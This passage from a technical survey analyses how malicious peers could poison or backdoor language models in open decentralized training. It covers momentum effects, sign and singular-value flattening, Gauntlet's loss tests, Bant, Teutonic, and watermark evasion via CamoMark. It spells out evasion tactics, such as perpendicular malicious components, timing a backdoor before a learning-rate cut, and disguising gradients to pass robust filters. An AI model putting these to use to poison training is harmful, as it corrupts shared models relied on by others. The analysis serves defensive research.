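Bans would take much longer in DiLoCo. In Gorbunov and colleagues' image tests, all seven attackers were usually banned within 150 steps. If the attackers cheat at every step and a single validator picks its target at random, finding all seven takes about 37 checks on average. With one check per round and H = 500, that is 37 rounds or 18,500 inner steps, more than a quarter of the 128 rounds in DiLoCo's main experiment. More validators would find the attackers sooner but leave fewer peers to train.

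The delay matters because clipping alone is unlikely to protect against seven attackers among 16 peers, or 44%. When honest pseudo-gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.1, colluders can match the honest signal once they make up 24% of the peers. Gorbunov and colleagues' proof allows for a limited number of harmful steps before the bans take effect, but it does not cover local training, where each harmful step would be a whole round.

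Validation would also be harder to get right. The protocol compares hashes, so a validator has to reproduce a gradient exactly. Nous Research warns that even two identical accelerators may give slightly different results, and such differences can build up over 500 steps. A validator would also need the AdamW averages that the peer started the round with, which DiLoCo peers never send. Peers could publish these averages, which would add traffic, or reset them at the start of each round, which would change the training method.

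### Medians that keep updates secret

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) goes further and computes a coordinate-wise median without revealing any peer's individual values. For each parameter, small committees count how many peers hold a value below a threshold, then adjust the threshold and recount until it is close to the median. Peers split their answers into secret shares, so the committees learn only a total with added noise. The method tolerates up to a quarter of participants being malicious and is designed for networks of up to a million participants.

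Its traffic is proportional to the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for model-sized updates. Touat and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 participants, a tenth of them malicious, the busiest participant would send and receive 392 gigabytes to find the median of one number from each participant. Each update in DiLoCo's main experiment has about 150 million entries. Peers who train on public text also have little need to keep their updates secret.

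## The outer step: momentum, learning rate and sign

After the peers combine their updates, the outer step uses the result to change the shared model. In DiLoCo, each combined update keeps moving the model for many rounds, so a malicious update that gets through can affect the model long after the network has expelled the peer that sent it.

### How long one bad update lasts

Suppose attackers add an error e to the combined update in a single round. DiLoCo's outer step adds the combined update to the momentum vector m and then moves the model by α times the sum of that update and μm. The error enters both terms, so the model moves by α(1 + μ)e at once. In the next round m still contains μe, which moves the model by another αμ²e, and the round after that adds αμ³e. The total is

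α(1 + μ + μ² + μ³ + …)e = αe / (1 − μ).

With DiLoCo's published settings, α = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, the model moves by 1.33e at once and by 7e in total.

| Rounds after the bad update | Movement in that round | Movement so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33e | 1.33e | 19% |
| 1 | 0.57e | 1.90e | 27% |
| 5 | 0.37e | 3.65e | 52% |
| 10 | 0.22e | 5.02e | 72% |
| 20 | 0.08e | 6.31e | 90% |

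About four fifths of the attack's effect comes in later rounds. At H = 500, the 20 rounds in the table correspond to 10,000 inner steps.

The total of 7e applies to directions that barely change the loss on honest data, where honest updates do not correct the displacement. Where the loss curves upwards, honest updates move the model back towards its old position. If the honest pseudo-gradient is a tenth as long as the displacement, the displacement peaks at about 2e three rounds after the attack and returns to zero after ten. The model then overshoots by about 0.7e, because the momentum vector has accumulated honest corrections.

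### Does momentum amplify attacks?

The factor of 7 applies to honest updates as well as malicious ones. If honest peers contribute s to every combined update and attackers contribute e, these contributions eventually move the model by 7s and 7e per round, so their ratio is the same as it would be without momentum.

Momentum softens a single attack by spreading its effect over several rounds. A plain outer step with α = 7 would have the same total effect but apply all 7e at once, and the run would probably be unstable. For the same reason, an attacker who waits until the last round of a DiLoCo run gets only 1.33e, while honest updates from earlier rounds have already had most of their effect.

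The outer settings also do not determine how far a sustained attack finally moves the model. If honest peers pull back with a tenth of the displacement in every round, the model settles where that pull equals the attackers' push e, at a displacement of 10e. As long as training remains stable, changing α or μ only changes how quickly the model gets there. To reduce the final displacement, a defense has to make e smaller.

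The main drawback of momentum is therefore that the model will keep moving in an attacker's direction even after the network identifies and expels the attacker.

### Cleaning the buffer after an expulsion

The simplest remedy is to set m to zero, but this also discards the momentum from honest peers. If they contribute about s in every round, m contains 10s, which would have moved the model by another 56.7s, as far as eight normal rounds or 6% of DiLoCo's 128-round experiment. After one bad round, m contains only e from the attackers, so a reset removes more honest movement than malicious movement unless e is more than ten times as long as s. After a long attack, m contains up to 10e from the attackers, and a reset makes sense once e is longer than s.

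A network that has kept the separate updates can make a more precise repair by running the combining rule again on the bad round without the expelled peers. The difference between the two results is e. If k rounds have passed since the bad round, the network subtracts μᵏe from m and moves the model back by α(1 − μᵏ⁺²)e/(1 − μ), which is 5.02e after ten rounds. The repair is exact only in directions where the loss is flat. In other directions, honest peers have already corrected part of the displacement, and the repair would correct that part again.

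Peers that combine their updates through a ring all-reduce don't have the individual updates, so they cannot calculate e. They would have to either reset the buffer or restore the model and m from a checkpoint saved before the attack, which loses all the training done since that checkpoint. These remedies follow from the formula for the outer step, but there seems to be no published test of them in DiLoCo.

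SparseLoCo avoids the problem because it has no outer momentum. A bad update moves the model by αe in its own round and has no later effect through the outer step. Each peer stores the unsent part of its updates in its own error-feedback buffer, so expelling a peer removes that part too.

### Momentum before or after the combining rule

DiLoCo applies momentum after combining the peers' pseudo-gradients. Each peer could instead keep a momentum vector for its own pseudo-gradients and send either that vector or the sum that Nesterov momentum requires. Sarfi and colleagues prove that the two arrangements are equivalent under plain averaging, since the average of several weighted sums is the weighted sum of the averages.

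This equality does not generally hold for a median. Suppose three peers send 0, 1 and 5 for some parameter in one round and 5, 1 and 0 in the next, with μ = 0.9.

| | Peer A | Peer B | Peer C | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Each peer's own momentum | 5 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

Applying momentum after averaging gives 0.9 × 2 + 2 = 3.8, the same as the average of the three peers' own momentum. Applying momentum after the median gives 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9, while the median of the peers' own momentum is 4.5. In this example, 4.5 is closer to the average of 3.8, but with other numbers, applying momentum after the median could be closer.

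The more general reason to apply momentum before the robust rule is that it shrinks the spread among honest workers' updates. Like SparseLoCo's error-feedback buffer, momentum builds up a constant signal faster than independent noise, and at μ = 0.9 the spread relative to the signal falls by a factor of 4.4. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a malicious shift repeated every round does not average out this way, so it becomes easier to detect.

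In the earlier example of a hidden attack on the median, where honest pseudo-gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.1, four attackers among 20 peers could push with about half the signal's strength, and eight could push with twice its strength. If every peer sent momentum instead, four attackers could push with about a ninth of the signal's strength, and eight with slightly less than half. Applying momentum after the median gives no such protection, because the median has already let the shift through.

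Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that memory of individual peers is necessary. For any procedure whose result stays the same when each round's messages are shuffled among the peers, they construct a simple convex problem on which the error cannot fall below the order of δσ² divided by the loss's curvature, where δ is the malicious share and σ² the gradient noise. A median followed by outer momentum is such a procedure, since the momentum accumulates past medians without recording which peer sent what. The theorem does not strictly cover a small DiLoCo run, because it requires at least 4(1 + log t) malicious peers for t rounds, which is about 24 for 128 rounds.

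The same paper proves that the error goes to zero as training continues if each worker uses momentum and the data is identically distributed. That guarantee depends on the same workers being malicious in every round. If the malicious group can change between rounds, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which a permissionless network does not do.

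*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021) tested worker momentum with two attacks and six defenses in 736 configurations, running each five times. Whenever an attack had cut the best accuracy by at least 20%, worker momentum raised it, and in more than 60% of those cases it recovered at least 20%. The experiments only covered training that exchanges gradients at every step.

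More momentum is not always better. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them malicious, and used a form of geometric median to combine the workers' momentum. The next table shows accuracy under an attack that adapts to the training.

| Weight of the newest gradient | Roughly how many rounds the average covers | Accuracy under attack |
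|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (no momentum) | 73.4% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 82.7% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 74.0% |
| 0.03 | 33 | 51.0% |

Long averages respond slowly when the right direction changes. This could be a serious limit in DiLoCo, where an average over ten rounds covers 5,000 inner steps and the whole run may have only 128 rounds.

### What it would cost DiLoCo to move its momentum

Sarfi and colleagues compared three arrangements on a 512-million-parameter model with eight honest peers and plain averaging.

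| Outer momentum | Loss |
|---|---|
| One shared buffer, as in DiLoCo | 2.760 |
| One buffer for each peer | 2.759 |
| None | 2.868 |

The first two are mathematically the same, so the difference of 0.001 comes only from numerical error. Dropping momentum raises the loss much more, and the increase grows with the number of peers. In experiments by Horoi and colleagues on a 178-million-parameter model, removing outer momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss by 0.6% with one peer, 1.4% with eight and 7.3% with 128.

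An operator who wants to use a median could therefore keep the benefit of momentum by moving it to the peers. This would take no extra memory, because typical implementations of DiLoCo already store a copy of the outer momentum on every peer. It would also remove most of the problem of cleaning the momentum after a peer is expelled, since that peer's momentum leaves the network with it. No one appears to have measured the loss with a median in place of the average.

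Open networks would face two complications. A newcomer's momentum buffer is empty, so its first message contains less signal than the others and the aggregation rule might treat it as an outlier. Momentum vectors are also as hard for other peers to check as SparseLoCo's messages. Peers could instead send plain pseudo-gradients and let everyone else calculate the momentum, but each peer would then have to store one buffer per participant. With 20 peers and 32-bit values, those buffers take only 12 gigabytes for a 150-million-parameter model, but several terabytes for a 72-billion-parameter model.

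### The outer learning rate

The outer learning rate α has two jobs, according to Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*. They study plain SGD on convex problems with identically distributed data and no attackers. Apart from constants, they bound the remaining excess loss after T rounds by

D²/(ηαTH) + ησ² max(α, 1)/n + Lη²σ²H,

where D is the initial distance from the optimum, η the inner learning rate and L the smoothness constant from the earlier theorems. The first term is the distance still to travel, the second is noise and the third is client drift. Raising α speeds up the travel and, above 1, adds noise. It does not affect the drift term, which depends on η. An operator can therefore lower η to reduce drift and raise α to keep the speed, which makes training behave more like SGD with large batches.

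The outer rate α can also make up for an inner rate that is too low. If each round closes 10% of the gap to the minimum with α = 1, it closes 20% with α = 2. A smaller α cannot correct for an inner rate so high that the local models diverge. Khaled and colleagues conclude that outer rates below 1 do not help optimization in the worst case, although they may help with generalization or when data differ. They find a similar role for the momentum-adjusted outer rate, which for DiLoCo is 7 rather than 0.7.

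Lowering η and raising α to compensate makes a fixed clipping threshold less protective. If the operator makes η ten times smaller and α ten times larger, honest pseudo-gradients shrink to about a tenth of their length, but attackers can still send updates of any length. The threshold would let through the same malicious update as before, and the outer step would scale it by a factor ten times larger. A threshold based on the median norm avoids this.

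The value of α affects both how fast a backdoor attack works and how long the backdoor lasts. In *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), attackers controlled 10% of the clients in a federated-learning system. These clients trained on data with a fixed trigger pattern for 300 rounds, before another 300 rounds of honest training. With a higher server learning rate (the equivalent of α), the backdoor succeeded sooner and more often, but it also faded faster once the attack stopped. At 0.1, the backdoor took longer to work but lasted longer. *BackFed* recommends 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise.

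That range is not a good guide for DiLoCo, because the experiments used small models that had already converged before the attack began, and the server had no momentum. But the pattern is what one would expect, because the outer step multiplies poisoned and clean updates by the same α.

The Covenant-72B team cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 late in its run, which would have had the same two effects. Each bad update after the cut would move the model 35% less, and honest training would take about 1.5 times as many rounds to erase an existing backdoor if nothing else changed. An attacker who knew the schedule would do best to plant a backdoor just before such a cut, so that it was learned at the high rate and faded at the low one.

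### Taking the sign of the combined update

DeMo's outer step moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of each entry in the combined update. Sarfi and colleagues describe this as a way to approximate the benefits of Adam, which SparseLoCo gets from its inner steps. Using only the sign also limits damage, because a malicious value, however large, cannot move a parameter further than an honest one would.

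The drawback of the sign operation is that it gives weak entries the same weight as strong ones. If honest peers contribute 1 to one parameter and 0.001 to another, an attacker who adds −0.002 to the second barely affects a plain step. After the sign operation, the second parameter moves in the wrong direction by as much as the first parameter moves.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the honest part of the average has normally distributed entries, and attackers who know it can add a vector of limited length. If progress is the inner product between the step and the honest part, attackers need a vector as long as the honest part to stop progress under a plain step. Under a sign step, they need only 54% of that length, because they can concentrate on the smallest entries, whose signs take the least change to flip.

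Suppose 4 of 20 peers collude, all updates are normalized, and the honest updates have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.1. The colluders' combined update can then be about 63% as long as the sum of the honest updates. In the worst case, a plain step would still make 37% of its normal progress. With a sign step, the colluders could flip 83% of the signs, and the model would move backwards.

This is close to a worst case. The attackers have to see the honest updates first, and in DeMo each message contains only a few wave patterns per block, so they cannot freely choose a value for every parameter. The result still suggests that taking the sign protects against a few huge values but makes coordinated small ones more effective.

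### Flattening the singular values

A related operation works on whole weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each connecting one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output, with a strength called a singular value. Iso-C, the merging rule that beat plain averaging in the comparison by Horoi and colleagues, keeps the patterns of the averaged pseudo-gradient but gives them all the same strength, the mean of the original singular values. IsoLoCo adds Nesterov momentum after this step.

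Horoi and colleagues obtained the following losses with a 178-million-parameter model and H = 30. Data-parallel training reached 2.881.

| Peers | DiLoCo | Iso-C without momentum | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.869 | 2.855 | 2.842 |
| 8 | 2.950 | 2.929 | 2.889 |
| 32 | 3.077 | 3.070 | 2.992 |
| 128 | 3.355 | 3.280 | 3.160 |

IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo grows with the number of peers but shrinks with longer rounds. With eight peers, its loss was 2.1% lower than DiLoCo's at H = 30 and 0.6% lower at H = 240.

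None of these runs had malicious peers, so any effect on security has to be inferred. Suppose the honest peers' average update for a small matrix has singular values of 6, 2 and 1 and almost nothing in a fourth direction, and an attacker adds a pattern of strength 0.2 in that direction. Flattening sets all four values to their mean, 2.3, which makes the malicious pattern more than 11 times as strong as before and equal to the strongest honest one. As with the sign, the attacker gains most where honest peers contribute least. In a real update, honest noise also occupies the weak directions, so the gain would depend on how much noise there is.

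Iso-C does not limit the size of the step either. If the attacker's pattern has strength 20 instead of 0.2, the mean rises to 7.25 and all four patterns take that value. Horoi and colleagues also tested a faster version that uses the root mean square instead of the mean, which would give 10.5 here. Both versions would need a norm limit on the individual updates first.

Horoi and colleagues ran an experiment for a different purpose that suggests a safer variant. With eight peers, lowering only the singular values above the mean gave a loss of 2.894, close to the 2.889 of full flattening, while raising only the weak values gave 2.931. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from restraining the strongest patterns, so an operator could get it without raising the weak ones. In the example, the malicious pattern would stay at 0.2, although the strongest honest pattern would still fall from 6 to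 2.3.

IsoLoCo flattens each combined update before adding it to the momentum, so any pattern that flattening amplifies would persist for many rounds. Flattening the final update instead would keep amplified patterns out of the momentum, and Horoi and colleagues found that this made the loss only slightly worse.

### Flattening under attack

Muon is an optimizer that flattens the momentum of each weight matrix at every step, setting all its singular values to about 1. Some versions of DiLoCo use it for the inner steps, where it limits only the updates of honest peers. Malinovsky and colleagues' Byzantine-Robust Muon flattens after aggregation. Each worker sends its momentum, and the server combines them with a robust rule, flattens the result and takes a step of fixed size. The server keeps no momentum of its own, so a bad message has no delayed effect.

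Malinovsky and colleagues prove a bound on the average size of the gradient during training, measured by the sum of its singular values. The noise part shrinks if workers average over more steps. The part due to differences between workers' data does not, and it is

4aζ / (1 − 4aB).

Here a is the robust rule's error as a multiple of the average distance between honest vectors, ζ is the fixed part of the data differences, and B scales the part that grows with the gradient. In the worst case a is at least 1/2, so the theorem applies only when B is below 1/2 and leaves an error of at least 2ζ. Measuring by singular values also magnifies noise by up to 32 times for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, because a little noise in each of 1,024 directions adds up. The proof covers one gradient per exchange, not H local steps.

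In the CIFAR-10 test with an adaptive attack, Muon reached 74.0% accuracy, and the next-best method, which took signs, reached 41.3%. The attack still lowered Muon's accuracy by 14 points, from 88.0%, and its accuracy on the worst of the ten classes fell from 72.4% to 25.1%.

Much of Muon's lead comes from better training rather than robustness. To separate the two effects, Malinovsky and colleagues ran two methods for 200 rounds from the same trained model. One flattened each matrix's singular values, and the other only scaled the matrix to a fixed norm.

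| | Flattening | Scaling only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Attack in a chosen direction | 83.7% | 82.3% |
| Reversed signs | 85.0% | 82.4% |

Flattening lost less accuracy under attack than scaling did, by 0.8 points in the first attack, which may be chance, and by 1.9 points in the second. If flattening generally amplified malicious patterns, it should have lost more, so this is mild evidence against a large effect. However, neither attack was designed to exploit the weak directions.

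The results for language are similar. Seven honest workers and two malicious ones trained a 38-million-parameter model to predict children's stories one byte at a time. When the server used Muon, perplexity per byte was 1.875 without an attack and 1.938 under the directional attack, compared with 2.268 and 2.358 when it used AdamW. Muon was clearly better, but the attack raised perplexity by about the same proportion with both optimizers.

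The choice of combining rule made a larger difference in a separate test on images. The attacker tested four candidate messages against the geometric median and sent the one that looked most harmful. Muon's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with plain averaging, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median.

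## Testing each update by its effect on the loss

Medians, filters and clipping only compare updates with one another or limit their size. A validator that holds some training text can test directly whether an update improves the model. It applies one peer's update to a copy of the model and measures the loss on that text before and after. This test does not need an honest majority, because the validator evaluates each update on data instead of comparing it with other peers' updates. The open runs Templar-1B and Covenant-72B both relied on this test.

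### How Gauntlet scores a peer

Both runs used Gauntlet, a scoring system that Lidin and colleagues introduced in 2025. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens. In each round, a validator does the following.

1. It checks that peers uploaded an update on time and in the right format.
2. It compares two values from each of a peer's weight arrays with its own copy of the model. The average difference, divided by the learning rate α, is the SyncScore. A peer fails if its SyncScore exceeds 3.
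3. It picks a few peers at random and applies each one's update Δ separately, with a step size s smaller than α. The result is LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − sΔ, D), where L is the loss and D a random sample of training data. A positive score means that the loss fell.
4. It ranks the tested peers by LossScore and enters the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. This updates each peer's LossRating.
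5. It measures LossScore again on the data that it had assigned to that peer for the round, and updates a running score u: u ← γu + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data). The constant γ sets how slowly u changes.
6. It multiplies the two results, PeerScore = u × LossRating, and admits the peers with the highest scores to the average.

Each failure in the first two steps multiplies u by 0.75, so five failures in a row leave a peer with 24% of its score.

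The validator uses a small step because one peer's update is noisier than the average of many. Larger steps more often raised the loss and gave inconsistent rankings. Even with small steps, a peer that kept the same strategy could get very different scores in adjacent rounds. Rankings within a round were more reliable, so Gauntlet keeps a rating instead of averaging raw scores.

Step 5 is meant to detect copied updates. Uploads are public, so a peer could resubmit someone else's update, or register several accounts and send the same update from each. An honest update should reduce the loss most on the data it was trained on. A copied update has no such advantage on the copier's assigned data, so the comparison is positive about half the time and u stays near zero.

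Payment grows with the square of a peer's lead over the lowest score, so a peer with three times the lead earns nine times as much. This encourages operators to combine their hardware in one strong peer. It does not deter an attacker who cares more about influencing the average than about earning tokens.

The settings of the two runs were as follows.

| | Templar-1B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
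| Parameters | 1.2 billion | 72 billion |
| Training method | DeMo | SparseLoCo |
| Inner steps per exchange | 1 | 30 |
| Rounds | 20,000 | about 6,200 |
| Training tokens | 100–200 billion | about 1.1 trillion |
| Updates admitted per round | 15 | at most 20 |
| Peers given the loss test per round | 5 | not published |

### What the loss test can and cannot see

For a small step, LossScore is approximately s times the inner product of the update and the gradient on the sampled data. The test therefore catches updates with reversed signs, which raise the loss, and random noise, which has no effect on average. It also catches updates computed from an outdated model if they no longer lower the loss.

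It barely measures the part of an update perpendicular to that gradient. Suppose an attacker trains honestly and then adds a perpendicular malicious vector, keeping the total length at 1 to satisfy the norm scaling. If the malicious part makes up 36% of the squared length, the honest part still has length 0.8, so LossScore falls by only 20%.

The attacker can make up for the 20% drop in its score with extra computation. In simulations by Lidin and colleagues, a peer that trained on 800,000 tokens per round got a clearly higher rating than one that trained on 400,000. If batch noise dominates the update, doubling the data makes an update of fixed length about 1.4 times as well aligned with the true gradient. An attacker that doubled its data would therefore still score 13% higher than an honest peer with the normal amount, even after the 20% drop.

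Backdoors are even harder to detect. Suppose a trigger phrase occurs in one of every million sequences and the backdoor raises the loss on those sequences by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.000005, and a test on 1,000 sequences has about a 0.1% chance of including the trigger.

An update that helps slightly less than it should can also pass, because a peer only has to score well enough to be admitted. Ranking compares updates only with each other, so if all five tested updates raised the loss, one would still come first.

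### How often the validator tests a given peer

In Templar-1B, the validator ran the loss test on five peers per round. The next table shows how often each peer would be tested, for different numbers of competing peers, if the validator picked the five uniformly at random.

| Competing peers | Chance of a test in one round | Average gap between tests | Chance of no test in 20 rounds | Chance that a round tests none of four colluders |
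|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 5 rounds | 1% | 38% |
| 50 | 10% | 10 rounds | 12% | 65% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 40 rounds | 60% | 90% |

Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated guide to the project, mentions about 200 GPUs and rounds of 84 seconds. If each GPU belonged to a separate peer, the validator would have tested each peer about once an hour. The validator ran the checks that need less compute on every admitted peer in every round, but those checks do not measure the loss.

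Gauntlet admits peers based on their record, so a bad update may get through even if it is tested in the same round. If γ is 0.9 and a peer has u = 0.5, one failed comparison lowers u only to 0.35. A peer with a strong rating could remain among the top 15 in the round when it first cheats. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, as well as the risk of malicious behavior that the scores never detect. Learn Bittensor describes a similar exploit, in which peers earned a high score and then switched off their machines, relying on their reputation.

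Testing every update in every round would help, and long rounds make that practical. Measuring the loss takes about a third as much compute per token as training. In Covenant-72B, the standard settings gave each peer about 11.8 million tokens per round. Suppose the validator tested 25 updates there, measuring the loss on 100,000 assigned and 100,000 random tokens before and after applying each update. This would take about 28% as much compute as one peer's training in that round. In Templar-1B, where the standard script processed about 400,000 tokens per round, testing only five updates this way would take 1.7 times as much compute as one peer's training.

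### Do 30 or 500 steps give a clearer signal?

An update's effect on the loss varies from one test sequence to the next, so the validator has to average over many sequences. The number needed depends on how well the update aligns with the true gradient. Making an update longer without changing its direction does not reduce that number, because the average gain and its variation grow together.

In the earlier simple model of a round, with σ² = 100, a signal of length 1 and identically distributed data, the cosine between an honest update and the true gradient is 0.10 at H = 1, 0.48 at H = 30 and 0.91 at H = 500. The number of test sequences needed is inversely proportional to the square of the cosine, so a validator would need about 1/23 as many at H = 30 as at H = 1, and about 1/84 as many at H = 500.

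The measured similarity between DiLoCo peers suggests a smaller improvement. If two honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.1, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.32 with their common signal. The validator would then need about a tenth as many sequences as for a single step. This remains a prediction, because neither run's published results include loss scores for different values of H.

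A clearer signal makes useless updates easier to identify, but a perpendicular malicious part still has almost no effect on the score. Long rounds also make copying harder to detect. The extra gain on an assigned sequence comes from that sequence's own contribution to the update, which is about the same size whether the round has one step or 500, while the noise in the comparison grows with the length of the whole update. In the simple model, the copying signal is therefore about 6 times weaker relative to the noise at H = 30 and 54 times weaker at H = 500. The validator can compensate by testing more assigned text.

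SparseLoCo probably weakens the copying signal further, because much of what a peer learns in a round stays in its error-feedback buffer. Lidin and colleagues kept the comparison in Covenant-72B but did not report how well it separated copiers from honest peers.

### Trust scores that can exclude an update immediately

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant* (2026), avoid Gauntlet's delay by testing every update before using it. The server holds a small dataset and calls the loss on it the trial function. Each worker's weight w changes according to

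wᵢ ← (1 − λ)wᵢ + λ × max(0, LossScoreᵢ) / (the sum of max(0, LossScoreⱼ) over all workers j),

where λ sets how quickly weights change. The memory in this formula protects honest workers who happen to draw a bad batch, but it also lets attackers keep weight they earned earlier. Bant therefore leaves out any update that fails to lower the trial loss in the current round, whatever the worker's weight.

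The convergence proof requires only one honest worker, but it leaves an error that depends on how much the workers' data differ and how well the trial data represent them. An extension covers local steps, but convergence worsens in proportion to the length of the round.

In one test, five simulated hospitals trained a small network to detect atrial fibrillation in heart recordings, and the server used 100 recordings from a public dataset. The table shows the square root of the product of sensitivity and specificity, where 1 is a perfect score. Zeno and FLTrust are older defenses that also use trusted data.

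| Method | No attack | False labels, 3 of 5 malicious | Random gradients, 3 of 5 | Inner-product manipulation, 4 of 5 | A Little Is Enough, 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bant | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.947 |
| Centered clipping with NNM | 0.954 | 0.840 | 0.562 | 0.027 | 0.876 |
| FLTrust | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.617 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| Zeno | 0.921 | 0.014 | 0.163 | 0.102 | 0.010 |

Centered clipping cannot be expected to survive a malicious majority, so the last column is the fairest comparison with it, and Bant did better there too. The damage to Bant is larger when measured by F1 score, which fell from 0.830 without an attack to 0.676 under inner-product manipulation.

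If Bant were used in an open language-model run, a trial set of a few hundred examples would almost certainly miss a backdoor trigger. Bant also gives more weight to updates that lower the loss more, so an attacker with extra hardware could gain a larger share of the average. Gauntlet limits this by giving all admitted peers about equal weight.

### What the open runs achieved

Templar-1B performed about as well as a model of the same size trained conventionally, with AdamW, for the same number of steps. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Templar-1B scored 71.4% on PIQA, a test of physical reasoning, against the AdamW model's 71.9%, and 59.2% on the easier ARC science questions, against 58.9%. Templar-1B's loss fell faster than the AdamW model's in the first half of the run, probably because peers competed to process more data than the standard script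 did.

Covenant-72B was competitive with two conventionally trained models of similar size.

| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |

A short final training phase on higher-quality data contributed a lot to the MMLU result, raising the score from 62.5%. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but it might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

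At least 70 different peers contributed to Covenant-72B, and none needed approval. The two runs therefore show that a good model can be trained with open entry. They are much weaker evidence that Gauntlet can stop a capable attacker, because nobody knows how many attackers took part or what they tried.

In an average Covenant-72B round, the validator left out 7.5 of the 24.4 submitted updates, or about 46,000 over the whole run. The limit of 20 updates per round cannot explain all of these exclusions, because the average round used only about 17. The rest may have been late, poor, copied or malicious, but Lidin and colleagues give no breakdown.

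Participants also had more reason to game the rewards than to sabotage the model. Peers in Covenant-72B were expected to have an expensive setup of at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, and they earned tokens for useful work. The published simulations of Gauntlet included an ordinary peer, one with extra data and one that had fallen three rounds behind, but not an attacker. Ordinary benchmarks would also not reveal a backdoor in the finished model.

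### Disclosed incidents and later runs

Learn Bittensor gives the clearest public account of an attack. One Christmas Day, someone disrupted the whole Templar network by sending pseudo-gradients with very large values. The developers spent 48 hours repairing the network and then strengthened its defenses. The guide doesn't give the year or the technical details, but the attack matches Lidin and colleagues' warning about a single oversized update. Learn Bittensor also puts the tolerance of AI training at only 5% to 7.5%, without explaining where the figure comes from.

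Covenant-72B had operational problems too. *Checkpoint-One*, an early progress report from Covenant AI, describes validators that ran out of memory and caused peers to lose synchronization. The team changed the reward mechanism during the run to reduce synchronization and timing errors. The result is therefore evidence for a system that its operators kept adjusting, not for a fixed set of rules.

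The project later split over who controlled the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 9. Covenant's founder accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, also an author of the Gauntlet paper, of suspending token payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves responded publicly without addressing the accusation. If it is true, one person could cut off the rewards that motivate honest work, no matter how well the validator scores updates.

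A replacement called Teutonic started four days later with a 0.9-billion-parameter model and a stated goal of one trillion parameters, according to TAO Daily's *teutonic is live*. Participants train complete models in any way they like, and a challenger replaces the current best model if it has a lower loss, so Teutonic does not combine pseudo-gradients.

dendriteholdings' *Teutonic I* describes a competition that ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026 and produced an 8.6-billion-parameter model. The evaluator ran both models on the same sequences and resampled the differences 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. A challenger won only if the lower confidence bound on its improvement exceeded 0.0015, at a significance level of 0.001. Of 2,163 challengers, 203 succeeded. If every challenger had been exactly 0.0015 better, luck alone would have produced only about two wins.

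The final model scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B. However, participants chose their own training data, and dendriteholdings does not document whether anyone checked it for benchmark questions.

This contest measures average loss much more carefully than Gauntlet does, but a harmful winner can do more damage. In a 20-peer average, a malicious update is averaged with 19 others, whereas a winning Teutonic model replaces the previous one. A challenger who trained well and also planted a backdoor could win, and later challengers would then start from the backdoored model.

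### A planted signal that survives robust aggregation

An experiment with watermarks shows how a small, repeated signal can get past filters. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) studies data owners who want to prove later that someone trained a model on their text. Each owner trains on text with a hidden statistical pattern, and the server tries to remove the pattern with a robust aggregation rule. The owners are thus in the same position as colluders who try to get a bias past a filter.

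Thirty clients fine-tuned models with 410 million to 1 billion parameters, and two of the clients used watermarked text. If the data was divided evenly, each client took 40 local steps per round on instruction data or 80 on web text, so the server filtered updates accumulated over those steps. The clients trained only small matrices added to the model.

Huang and colleagues measured success with a p-value, the probability of finding such a strong pattern in a model that never trained on the watermarked text. They counted anything below 0.05 as a detection. A standard watermark called KGW+ gave these results for the 600-million-parameter Qwen model on instruction data:

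| Combining rule | p-value |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| Filtering | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| No-Regret | 6 × 10⁻⁴³ |
| RandEigen | 0.385 |

Filtering and No-Regret are variance filters that lose their theoretical guarantees on large models. RandEigen projects the updates onto random low-dimensional subspaces and looks for outliers there, and it removed the watermark.

Huang and colleagues then designed CamoMark to evade this filter. Each watermarking client also trains a second model on its own clean data to estimate an honest gradient. The client then adjusts the numerical representation of the watermarked text, without changing the words, until the resulting gradient resembles the honest one. Under RandEigen, CamoMark's p-values were between 0.004 and 0.046 for all six combinations of three models and two datasets.

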